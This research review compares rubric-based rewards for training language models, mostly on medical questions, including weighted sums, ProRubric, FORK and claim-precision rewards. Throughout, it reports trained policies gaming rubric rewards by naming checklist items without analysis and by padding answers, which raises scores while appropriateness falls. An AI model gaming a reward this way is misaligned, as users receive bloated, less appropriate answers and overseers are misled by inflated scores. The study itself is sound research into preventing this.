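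Medical schools have had a similar problem with human candidates. In an objective structured clinical examination, students rotate through short stations, and examiners often mark them against a checklist. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* describes the concern that a candidate can pick up many marks, miss something essential and still pass. One alternative is to rate whole domains of skill. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* reports growing evidence that domain ratings are more reliable, but concludes that no method is best overall. However, in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a checklist and an overall rating both distinguished levels of expertise among 45 physicians, and the checklist was more reliable.

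### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

To look for compensation in a trained policy, the researchers scored Qwen3-4B on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage was its score on case-specific criteria, which resemble those it had trained on. Appropriateness was its score on physician-consensus criteria, which assess whether the response makes the right decision for the user. Training with the ordinary weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

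Most of the fall in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps. When the researchers repeated the runs and scored them every 50 steps on a sample of 300 prompts, the score dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 and ended at 23.8.

One user in the benchmark writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One requires an emergency referral that is concise and direct enough not to distract the user from seeking care. The other requires the response to ask about, or allow for, the circumstances that determine whether the baby needs emergency care.

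A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced both scores. Its agreement with physicians on such criteria was 0.62, and physicians' agreement with each other averaged 0.65 on the same scale, so it is a reasonable substitute for them, though its scores are not clinical trial evidence. All three judges tested scored the trained model lower, but the size of the decline depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.6-luna scored the untrained model at 33.7 and the trained one at 14.4, while the score from a judge in the same family as the training judge fell only 8.2 points, from 78.0.

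### What the reward pays for before training

The researchers also tested the incentive directly, without training a model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward, on a scale of 0 to 100. The table compares the weighted sum with three alternatives: the same criteria in groups where every criterion must hold, one overall score from a judge that reads the whole checklist, and the researchers' own method, ProRubric.

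| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped, same wording | One overall score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

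The first row is the paper's best evidence that adding up criteria is the fault. A bare mention earns 7.3 points when the judge scores each criterion separately, and none when the same criteria must all be met together.

The needless test is evidence against the view that adding up criteria is the fault. It loses no points under the sum because the key has a gap: no criterion forbids it. Grouping the criteria without rewording them barely changes that. The edit is heavily penalized only when ProRubric adds text about failures or when the judge gives an overall score. The criteria are unchanged when the judge gives an overall score, so the judge must be applying a standard of its own. An overall score therefore changes more than the arithmetic, because it lets the judge penalize faults that the criteria don't list.

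Deleting the key recommendation lowers the score only slightly under any of the four rewards, although grouping should in theory make the drop large. Perhaps the untrained model's answers rarely completed the group that contained the recommendation, so there was little credit to lose.

### How ProRubric works

ProRubric starts from an ordinary checklist and rewrites it once, before training. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of the task, such as ruling out an emergency, working out the cause and deciding where to send the patient. It then describes each dimension in a short paragraph whose last sentence, the failure clause, names conditions under which the dimension scores zero. Each dimension's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

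Let $q_i$ be 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$, which means satisfying a positive criterion or avoiding a negative one, and 0 otherwise. For dimensions $I_1, \dots, I_K$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|.$$

A single zero makes the product zero, so one missed criterion forfeits the whole dimension.

Suppose a dimension has three criteria worth 1 point each. The policy satisfies two of them 90% of the time and the third, a difficult decision, 20% of the time. Under a sum, making any one of them 10 percentage points more likely adds 0.1 points on average. Under the product, the same improvement adds more for the difficult decision than for an easy criterion. If the criteria are independent, it adds an average of 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.24 points for the difficult decision and 3 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.05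 points for an easy one.

The drawback appears when the policy almost never gets the decision right. If it does so 1% of the time, a response has only a 0.8% chance of completing the dimension, and a group of eight responses (the number sampled per prompt in these runs) has about a 6% chance of including at least one that completes it. In the other groups, all the responses score the same on that dimension, so GRPO has no differences to learn from there.

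In practice, the judge reads each dimension's paragraph, including its failure clause, and returns one verdict; no program multiplies anything. For the car accident, ProRubric turned the 32 criteria into four dimensions.

| Dimension | Weight | The dimension fails if the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency recognition | 59 | omits urgent evaluation, omits advice about not eating or drinking, or presents the situation as non-urgent |
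| Possible causes | 118 | gives only benign explanations, omits how pain in one region can come from another, or states a definitive diagnosis |
| Expected workup | 36 | doesn't outline the workup, or omits CT scans of both regions |
| Communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon, or ends without a summary of the safety message |

Failure clauses are penalties, and some penalize errors. In this example, two of the ten conditions penalize wrongly saying that the situation isn't urgent or that the diagnosis is certain. Most of the others penalize omissions. An invented statistic about whiplash would trigger none of the ten.

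ProRubric still adds the dimension scores together, so an answer that scores zero on emergency recognition can earn the other 174 of 233 points, or 75%. The list of possible causes counts twice as much as recognizing the emergency, only because the original checklist gave it more points. ProRubric reduces the number of things a policy can trade against each other from 32 to four, but the trade that worried the researchers most is still possible.

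### Taking the method apart

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B three times under each of many versions of the medical reward. The most informative versions are below, with their average response lengths.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
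| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Weighted sum, shorter response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, reweighted criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

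Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovers 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum lost. Aggregation therefore has a real effect, which also appears in a model twice the size. Rewriting the groups and adding failure clauses raises the recovery to 10.8 points.

All-or-nothing credit doesn't seem to be essential, because partial credit does about as well. Separate dimensions don't matter much for appropriateness either, though using a single dimension lowers coverage somewhat. With only one verdict per response, about two thirds of the sampled groups received identical rewards and so gave the policy no learning signal. In all the successful versions, the judge never scores a criterion alone and adds it to a total.

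Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points on average, and the drop ranged from 0.9 to 4.0 points across the three paired runs. This probably underestimates what the clauses contribute, because the researchers deleted only sentences with explicit failure wording and left other descriptions of failure in the text.

Shortening the answers barely helped, but they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't show what would happen at that length.

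The strongest result for ProRubric comes from combining it with a KL penalty, which discourages a policy from drifting from the untrained model. At a moderate setting, ProRubric reached an appropriateness of 48.0 and coverage of 30.5, while the weighted sum reached 27.9 and 27.7. At the strongest setting, both policies stayed close to the untrained model and the gap in appropriateness shrank to 4.3 points, just below the 5 that the researchers had predicted.

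A model fine-tuned to imitate RubricHub's sample answers, with no reinforcement learning, did better still, scoring 66.3 for appropriateness. RubricHub had chosen each sample as the best of six by rubric score, so a rubric can apparently pick out good answers from a small set and still be a bad target for hundreds of training steps. However, the fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, while ProRubric stayed about level.

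### How much the experiments say about balance

The failure of the reweighted rubric as a reward provides almost no evidence about balance, because its penalties were small and none applied to false statements as such. The reweighting tripled the weight of critical criteria (13.5% of all criteria), set the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and gave criteria about needless tests a weight of −1. Those last criteria were only 2.6% of the total, or fewer than one in a typical rubric of 30. If the −1 is on the same scale as RubricHub's usual weights of 7 or 8, the penalties made up well under 1% of the rubric's total weight.

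It is more informative about compensation. If the criteria started with similar weights, the critical ones' share of the positive points rose from about 14% to nearly 40%. A policy that had neglected them because they earned too few points should have improved, but appropriateness did not change. The low weight of critical decisions is therefore unlikely to be the main problem. The remaining possible causes are the judge's separate verdicts and the lack of a penalty for extra material.

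In a control that tests the key better, the researchers kept the weighted sum and added one criterion to every rubric. To meet it, a response had to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The criterion made up between a sixth and a third of the new total weight, depending on the rubric. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as it rose from grouping the original criteria, and coverage did not fall. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised its score from 36.8 to 43.1.

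The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it is nearly the same as what the physician criteria measure, which is a fair reason for caution about the size of the gain. The training judge also applied the criterion imprecisely. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro rechecked a sample of the failures the judge had recorded on the untrained model's answers, about half were unwarranted. Even so, a weighted sum with a substantial penalty for irrelevant material did much better than one without it. And since the criterion and the grouping helped more together than either did alone, they probably correct partly different faults.

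The added criterion mainly discouraged length. Adding rubric terms to answers raised the share that failed the criterion from 54% to 82%, but deleting the key sentence raised that share only to 57%. The result is therefore stronger evidence for penalizing irrelevant assertions than for penalizing false ones, and a balanced key could do both.

### Where the explanation runs out

ProRubric's appropriateness remains 17 points below the untrained model's. The researchers point out that the untrained model gives cautious answers that fail most of the case-specific requirements, so the two aren't equally useful. When judges compared whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's over the untrained model's in about two thirds of the cases it decided, but GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%.

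Results in science differ from those in medicine. To compare subjects, the researchers used four general criteria, including addressing the main request first and leaving out unhelpful material.

| Domain | Change from untrained, weighted sum | Change from untrained, ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

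In science, where a criterion might ask for the derivation of a threshold energy, policies earned nothing for just naming an item. They could still earn points by adding correct material that nobody had requested. Grouping the science criteria without changing their wording, scoring them as a whole, or rewriting them one at a time each recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Much of ProRubric's recovery in science therefore came from new text, including failure conditions made from the rubric's pitfalls.

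The researchers cite the decline of the RaR-Science rubrics, which already had negative weights, as evidence that weighting doesn't help. But the sample pitfalls in these rubrics penalize omissions, so the decline doesn't count against penalties for false or irrelevant claims.

### Softer vetoes and unequal verdicts

Other attempts to replace the sum suggest that strictness can backfire. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, had a language model mark which criteria depend on others. Credit for using evidence, for example, might depend on the facts being right. If a response fails the first criterion, their method reduces the credit for the second. For a criterion with judge score $p$ and one prerequisite whose probability of being met is $q$, the adjusted score is

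$$p\,\bigl(q + (1-q)\lambda\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ is 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 if the second criterion applies only when the first is met. If evidence use scores 0.9 but the facts are probably wrong, with $q$ = 0.1, a strong dependency cuts the score to 0.25. An error can then cost more than the points of its own item, without anyone listing further false statements.

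On 500 HealthBench cases, the weighted sum scored 56.7 and this method scored 62.9. A strict version, which cancelled dependent credit outright, scored 54.6. The researchers suggest that strict cancellation removes deserved credit when the judge makes mistakes. A simple calculation supports this explanation, since a judge that is right 92% of the time on each of eight satisfied criteria would confirm all eight only about half the time. ProRubric limits this problem by having the judge give one verdict on the whole group. *RUBAS* (2026), a reward for the safety of AI agents, applies its veto only to criteria marked as non-negotiable.

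Lv and colleagues also wrote the dependencies into the criteria and kept the weighted sum. Averaged over three benchmarks and two models, this recovered about half of the improvement, so here too rewording the criteria achieved part of what changing the arithmetic could. But their scores measure how well responses satisfy rubrics, so they can't show whether appropriateness would have fallen as it did for Qwen3-4B.

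Even a plain sum may not weigh items as the key's author intended. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, compare a judge's average score for responses that satisfy a criterion with its average for those that don't. The larger this gap, the more the criterion moves the reward, so a key with equal points can still be unbalanced. For example, if a presence item and a false item each carry 5 points, but the gap is 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second, the false item has half the influence.

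Scaling up the weaker items doesn't reliably help. When Fan and colleagues equalized the gaps using the correct labels, the share of response groups that one judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one data set, partly because the scaling magnified the judge's errors. Limiting how much any criterion could separate two responses worked better. But they defined the correct ranking by the number of criteria satisfied, which assumes that satisfying one criterion can properly compensate for failing another.

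### Whether inclusion and accuracy are one quality

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* abandons fixed points altogether. Its method, Rubric Response Theory, treats a rubric like an exam and estimates the single level of quality that best explains a response's passes and failures. The probability that response $i$ passes criterion $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \Phi\bigl(a_j(z_i - b_j)\bigr),$$

where $z_i$ is the response's quality, $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. A network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the prompt and criterion, and the estimate of $z_i$ becomes the reward.

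The method counts an avoided pitfall as a pass, like any satisfied criterion. If responses of a certain quality avoid a pitfall 90% of the time, falling into it pulls the estimate down nine times as strongly as avoiding it pushes the estimate up. An advantage is that a mistake good responses rarely make can carry a heavy penalty without a large hand-set weight.

One model met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria when trained with the method than with the weighted sum, and two others showed almost no difference. Each condition was run once. The method led to shorter responses in all 12 comparisons. For Qwen3.5-2B, typical response length grew by 22% with the method and 134% with the weighted sum, so the method seems to reduce padding even where it doesn't improve coverage.

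But the model assumes that every criterion becomes easier to pass as quality rises. This is plausible when comparing a weak language model with a strong one, since the strong one's responses will usually contain more of the required facts and fewer errors. It is less plausible when comparing several responses from the same policy to the same question, because they differ in how much they include. Including more makes it easier to cover the required facts but harder to avoid errors.

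The survey model of acquiescence describes this situation better. Presence items would reflect knowledge plus a readiness to assert things, while absence items would reflect knowledge minus that readiness. A single quality score fitted to a key that is nine-tenths presence items would then partly measure readiness to assert. Because the method requires $a_j$ to be positive, it couldn't represent a pitfall that high-scoring responses commit more often. It would tend to treat the pitfall as uninformative and give it little influence, although a balanced key needs that item most.

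The evidence on this is indirect. Verdicts on different criteria correlate weakly, averaging 0.04 in medicine and 0.12 in one of the science sets. The fitted quality accounts for 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs, which favours a single quality. However, two of the four data sets come from RubricHub, where absence items are so scarce that an average over all pairs would barely reflect them. During the training run that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, satisfaction rose for presence items and fell for absence items, as one would expect from two traits. Responses sampled at a single point in training might show a different pattern, though.

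When the researchers simulated a judge that was more lenient toward longer responses, Rubric Response Theory recovered the correct training signal slightly less well than a plain count of satisfied criteria in all 19 comparisons. They suggest estimating more than one quality for rubrics with explicit tradeoffs.

Researchers could test the assumption by sampling many responses to each prompt from one policy, scoring presence and absence items separately, and correlating the two scores within each prompt. A clearly positive correlation would justify a single estimate. If the correlation were negative, a policy could raise its estimated quality by becoming less accurate, and the rubric would need enough absence items to measure accuracy separately.

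## The view that precision should be measured over the whole response

Someone has to write false items and failure clauses before seeing the response, which limits the errors they can catch. One line of a key can give the right first dose for the patient with acidosis, about 150 mEq, but no list can cover every wrong dose. An item that penalizes 780 mEq would not penalize 1,500 mEq, and an answer that avoids both can still be wrong about potassium, the blood values or the cause of the acidosis. The author could widen the item to cover any wrong dose, and then any wrong statement, but it would then be just an instruction to the judge to check everything.

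Training adds to the difficulty because the policy changes while the list stays the same. Once the policy stops making the listed errors, only unlisted ones remain. Padding is even harder to list, since almost any true sentence would be padding in some answers.

If no rubric can list every possible false claim, the judge could instead check whether each sentence of the finished response is true and whether the answer needed it. The chance of catching a false claim would then depend on what the judge knows rather than on what the rubric's author foresaw. Ryu and colleagues built a reward called FORK on this idea.

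### Where the measure comes from

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) made it common to check a long text piece by piece. To measure the accuracy of biographies written by language models, annotators split each one into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia. The score is the share of these facts that Wikipedia supports. The ChatGPT of the time scored 58%.

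The score measures only precision, so a model can raise it by writing less. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that contains no errors but omits how she came to the throne after being excluded from the succession. A training reward based on precision therefore also needs a measure of coverage, which rubrics already provide.

### How FORK scores a response

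The judge first grades the response against the ordinary rubric to measure its coverage. It then works through the response in units, roughly sentences and list items.

For each criterion the response met, the judge identifies the sentences that met it, and those sentences share one point of credit equally. A sentence that meets a criterion alone gets 1, and each of four sentences that meet it together gets 0.25. A sentence that helps meet several criteria gets the sum of its credit from each.

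Next, the judge sets a threshold, the least credit a sentence must have to count as necessary in this answer. When a question calls for a list, each sentence gets less credit, so the threshold should be low. A sentence with no credit is never necessary. The judge also strikes out any sentence that repeats an earlier necessary one.

In a separate step, the judge labels each sentence correct, incorrect, uncertain or, if it asserts nothing, not applicable. One wrong claim makes the whole sentence incorrect. Precision, $P$, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. FORK combines it with coverage, $R$, in an F-beta score:

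$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. A larger $\beta$ gives coverage more influence.

Suppose a policy answers the bicarbonate question in six sentences, and the judge sets the threshold at 0.50.

| Sentence | Credit | Necessary | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full correction takes 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. | 2.00 | Yes | Yes |
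| Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours. | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Correcting faster than that is dangerous. | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| The first dose is therefore about 150 mEq. | 0.50 | No, a repeat | Yes |
| Bicarbonate has no effect on potassium. | 0 | No | No |
| Baking soda is the same compound. | 0 | No | Yes |

The answer meets the items for the formula, the working, the dose and the reason for a partial correction, which are worth 17 of the 22 positive points. Coverage is 0.77, precision is 3/6 and $F_1$ is 0.61. Without the last three sentences, coverage would still be 0.77, but $F_1$ would rise to 0.87. The standard reward would be the same for both versions.

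The false sentence about potassium lowers the score as much as the harmless one about baking soda. Neither earns rubric credit, so FORK counts neither as necessary, whether or not the judge finds them true. Even the correct warning, that bicarbonate can lower potassium dangerously, would reduce the score by the same amount, because potassium isn't in the rubric. FORK's check on facts matters only for sentences that earn rubric credit. FORK penalizes other falsehoods as padding, along with any useful information the rubric's author left out.

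FORK also doesn't weight errors by how serious they are. If 10 of 20 sentences are good and coverage is 0.6, making one good sentence false lowers $F_1$ from 0.55 to 0.51, or slightly further if the response also loses a criterion. A tenfold overdose and a misdated discovery would reduce precision by the same amount. In a balanced key, the author can penalize the overdose more heavily.

### What it did in training

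Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts with FORK and with several other rewards. GPT-5.4 graded the results. All figures in the table except length are percentages, and the win rates are against the untrained model.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Characters | Win rate on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 | – |
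| Standard coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 | 7.1 |
| Absence items reweighted | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 9,106 | 6.3 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 | 18.5 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 | 71.6 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 | 74.1 |

Compared with the standard reward, FORK lowered coverage by 3.2 points, doubled precision and cut length by more than half. With β = 1.25, it had no loss of coverage, reaching a coverage of 35.8 and a precision of 49.0 in responses less than half as long as the standard ones. That version satisfied 34.9% of presence items, almost as many as the standard reward's 35.3%. It satisfied 42.9% of absence items, compared with 37.2% for the standard reward and 40.4% for the untrained model. So the policy can learn to include more without getting worse at avoiding faults.

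The science results are similar, though the gap is smaller. FORK with β = 1.25 beat the untrained model on 61.5% of RubricHub's science prompts, compared with 38.6% for the standard reward, and lost one point of coverage. On ResearchQA, a separate set of research questions, FORK's win rate was 67.1%, compared with 16.1% for the standard reward, but it lost 5.5 points of coverage.

GPT-5.4 rated the factual correctness of the medical responses on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.90 before training, 3.77 after training with the standard reward, and 4.81 after training with FORK (β = 1). FORK prevented nearly all of the decline, but it didn't make answers more accurate than before training. The ratings are based on the number of errors, and FORK's answers were 45% longer than the untrained model's, so the share of false claims may still have fallen somewhat.

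The policy trained with the "overall preference" reward had a win rate within three points of FORK's. The judge for this reward compares each new response with one from the untrained model, with no fixed weighting of coverage, correctness and necessity. The win rates were close partly because the judge's instructions count errors on nearly the same scale as the evaluation, so the policy was trained on criteria similar to the test's. Still, most of the improvement in win rate doesn't seem to require sentence-by-sentence scoring. The clearer benefit of that scoring is coverage, which was five points higher under FORK.

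### Choosing the combination and the units

Precision and coverage both depend on how the reward combines them. When Ryu and colleagues used a simple average of the two, precision was only 2.1 points higher than with $F_1$, while coverage was 6.3 points lower, at 26.2. In an average, a point of precision always makes up for a lost point of coverage. In $F_1$, a small gain in coverage is worth $(P/R)^2$ times as much as an equal gain in precision, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is coverage. A point of coverage is therefore worth about four points of precision at the untrained model's levels, but only about half a point at the levels the standard reward produced. This means $F_1$ gives the most reward for improving whichever is lower. Raising β to 2 reduced precision to 43.6 without raising coverage above the level reached with β = 1.25.

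Sharing out rubric credit also works better than asking the judge directly whether each sentence is necessary, with a win rate of 68.0% compared with 44.0%. To see why, Ryu and colleagues deleted sentences from 40 responses, starting with those each method marked as unnecessary. Coverage hardly fell with the credit method until 40% of the sentences were gone, but fell steadily from the start with the direct question.

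Padding goes unpenalized when it shares a unit with something necessary. This may be why, in the version with the direct question, splitting responses at line breaks instead of sentences produced answers of 5,775 characters instead of 4,312. A policy could also exploit sentence units by packing more into each sentence. Falsehoods are harder to hide this way, because one wrong claim makes the whole unit incorrect if the judge notices it.

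### Two attempts to balance the rubric

Two of the failed rewards in the table kept the weighted sum but used rubrics meant to be more balanced. At first, they look like evidence against balanced keys.

One of them is the reweighting of absence items described earlier. The judge was told to weight each item so that violating it would lose the answer at least as many points as it could gain by satisfying more presence items, even if that took a weight several times the highest in the rubric. Precision still ended at 24.2, below the standard reward's 25.5. I think the most likely reason is that these items catch few errors whatever their weight, as the earlier arithmetic suggested.

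The judge's weighting method probably made things worse. The judge set new weights for each response, based partly on what that response had done, so two responses with identical verdicts could get different scores. Suppose each earns 50 of 100 presence points and avoids the one fault on the list. If the judge gives that fault a weight of 10 for one response and 50 for the other, they score 0.55 and 0.67, and GRPO would treat the gap as a difference in quality. The judge also had to classify an item as absence-based even if most of it required content and only one clause prohibited something, so some of the added weight rewarded inclusion.

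The other reward added two general criteria to every rubric. One required every part of the response to be necessary, with nothing "repeated, padded, tangential, or included only to sound thorough", and the other required every claim to be correct and supported. In principle these criteria cover every possible falsehood, but precision rose by only 2.1 points, the medical win rate was 4.3%, and the factual correctness rating didn't improve.

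The low weight of the added criteria may explain part of this failure. Li and colleagues report more than 30 criteria per medical prompt on average, so two added criteria of typical weight would make up about 6% of the total. An answer could fail both and recover the points by satisfying two more presence items. The criterion that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added to every rubric had much more weight and helped much more.

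The wording of the criteria may matter even more. Both are all-or-nothing, and in the untrained model's answers fewer than half the sentences were both necessary and correct. If nearly every sampled response fails a criterion, that criterion gives GRPO almost no training signal. A response that cut its padding from 20 sentences to 5 would still fail, whereas under FORK its precision would rise with each padding sentence removed.

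Neither experiment gave the judge many specific falsehoods to look for, so it is still unknown how well a key would work if its false items were taken from the policy's own errors.

### Written lists of faults

Two variants of FORK came closer to testing a list. Both kept the $F_1$ formula but judged precision with criteria written for each prompt. One variant used a fixed list, which a language model wrote from the differences between an answer from the untrained model and one from a policy already trained on the standard reward. The other updated its list throughout training, with the language model writing new criteria based on the policy's current answers.

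Ryu and colleagues compared the results under their usual instructions for rubric-free judging and under a second set from another research group.

| Measure of precision | Coverage | Precision | Win rate, usual instructions | Win rate, other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of faults | 38.0 | 35.1 | 20.7 | 88.6 |
| Changing list of faults | 36.8 | 39.3 | 14.3 | 65.2 |
| Direct questions about each sentence | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 | 84.6 |
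| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 84.8 |

Under the usual instructions, the lists did far worse than FORK, which supports the view that general checks work better than written faults. Under the other instructions, the fixed list did slightly better than FORK and had the highest coverage in the table. Its responses averaged 6,748 characters, nearly twice the length of FORK's, and the usual instructions penalize long answers. On HealthBench, FORK won by 41.5 points under the usual instructions and by 8.3 under the others. Whether a list of faults is a poor substitute for FORK therefore depends largely on how much one objects to long responses.

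These lists didn't consist of false items either. The changing list could not contain any, because its instructions banned quoting or paraphrasing particular sentences and required each criterion to make sense for any answer to the question. A typical criterion was a rule against repeating an earlier point. The fixed list could include a test such as whether a stated dose is standard, but the judge still had to know the standard dose.

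### Rewards that count claims

Other researchers have trained policies on the precision of individual claims, usually with a source to check them against. The results are best when the source contains everything the response should say. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the policy wrote medical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and the reward was the $F_1$ of its claims, checked against the conversation. Precision rose from 84.4% to 89.9% and coverage from 64.6% to 69.2%. The same tool supplied both the reward and these scores. When GPT-5 compared notes on a second data set for factuality, it chose those of the trained and untrained models about equally often.

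Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to distinguish false statements from unrequested ones, which FORK treats equally. Their judge checks each claim in a caption against the video. In the precision score, a supported claim gets full credit if it also appears in a reference caption and half credit if it doesn't, and an unsupported claim gets none. On one benchmark, the trained model's precision was 48.2%, compared with 33.4% for the original model, while coverage fell from 38.3% to 36.3%. Some of the change may come from the captions the model learned to imitate before reinforcement learning. A similar rule in FORK would give the true warning about potassium more credit than the false reassurance.

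For questions without a source document, the judge has to search for evidence. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used web searches to check every claim in long answers by Llama 3.1 8B. They first rewarded precision alone, then added a bonus for the number of supported claims or for answers a judge preferred to the untrained model's. The results below are averages over six sets of questions.

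| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge's comparison | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The third row had the highest precision and the most supported claims, but also the worst win rate. The policy had learned to add true statements of little relevance. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law. FORK's test of necessity matters because a check for truth alone doesn't prevent this padding.

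Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reran this method and four others on one base model and found almost no improvement over the untrained model. They ran the method from Chen and colleagues with only a tenth of the original training, so their result doesn't refute the original one. But they confirmed that the loophole exists, because the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, even when it included the judge's comparison.

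### How much confidence these rewards demand

The designs differ in how sure a policy must be before another claim raises its expected reward. Suppose a response has $S$ good claims out of $T$, and the reference contains $K$ points, each of which one good claim covers. Then $F_1 = 2S/(T+K)$. Adding a claim that is good with probability $q$ raises the expected score when

$$\frac{2(S+q)}{T+K+1} > \frac{2S}{T+K}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{S}{T+K} = \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

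The same reasoning gives a threshold for other rewards. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) counts the correct claims and subtracts a small fixed penalty for every claim, right or wrong, because otherwise the policy could raise its reward by making many doubtful claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 if retrieved evidence supports everything in the response and 0 otherwise.

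| Reward | A further claim pays if its chance of being good exceeds |
|---|---|
| Precision alone | The response's current precision |
| $F_1$ | Half the response's current $F_1$ |
| Correct claims minus a fixed cost per claim | The fixed cost, if a correct claim earns 1 |
| All or nothing | No threshold, as a further claim never helps |

When the reward measures only precision, the safest strategy is to make one certain claim and stop. The all-or-nothing reward also favors making fewer claims, since a response with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, passes only 36% of the time. To preserve useful content, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* relies on a penalty for drifting from the original model.

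$F_1$ is surprisingly tolerant of guesses. The confidence a claim needs before adding it improves the score can never exceed 50%, and at FORK's average $F_1$ of 0.375 it would be about 19%. FORK's formula differs in detail, because its coverage is weighted and one sentence can meet several criteria, but it too requires less confidence in the next claim when the response is worse. A balanced key that caught every error and deducted as much for a false claim as it awarded for a correct one would require 50% confidence from the outset. FORK catches more errors than any realistic list of them would, but it deducts little for each.

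### What the judge has to know

FORK's judge receives no documents and marks sentences correct or incorrect from its own medical knowledge, so it may miss misconceptions it shares with the policy. In an extreme case from 2023, Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge biographies it had written, using only its memory. It estimated that 90% of the facts were right, while human checkers put the figure at 58%. Its estimate fell to 65% when it was given passages from Wikipedia. Judges now have far more knowledge, but the policies they grade also make subtler errors.

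Ryu and colleagues tested five candidate judges on 40 responses, comparing their verdicts with the majority verdict of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

| Candidate judge | Criteria met | Necessity, asked directly | Necessity threshold | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.591 | 0.348 | 0.679 | 0.350 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.606 | 0.563 | 0.688 | 0.677 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.639 | 0.447 | 0.711 | 0.579 |
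| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.735 | 0.575 | 0.780 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (chosen) | 0.719 | 0.534 | 0.760 | 0.703 |

The chosen judge's correlation on factual correctness, 0.703, is about as high as its correlation on ordinary criteria. But the choice of judge matters much more for facts, where correlations range from 0.350 to 0.703 across judges. The reference verdicts also come from frontier models, and no clinician checked the sentences, so an error that the models share would count as correct.

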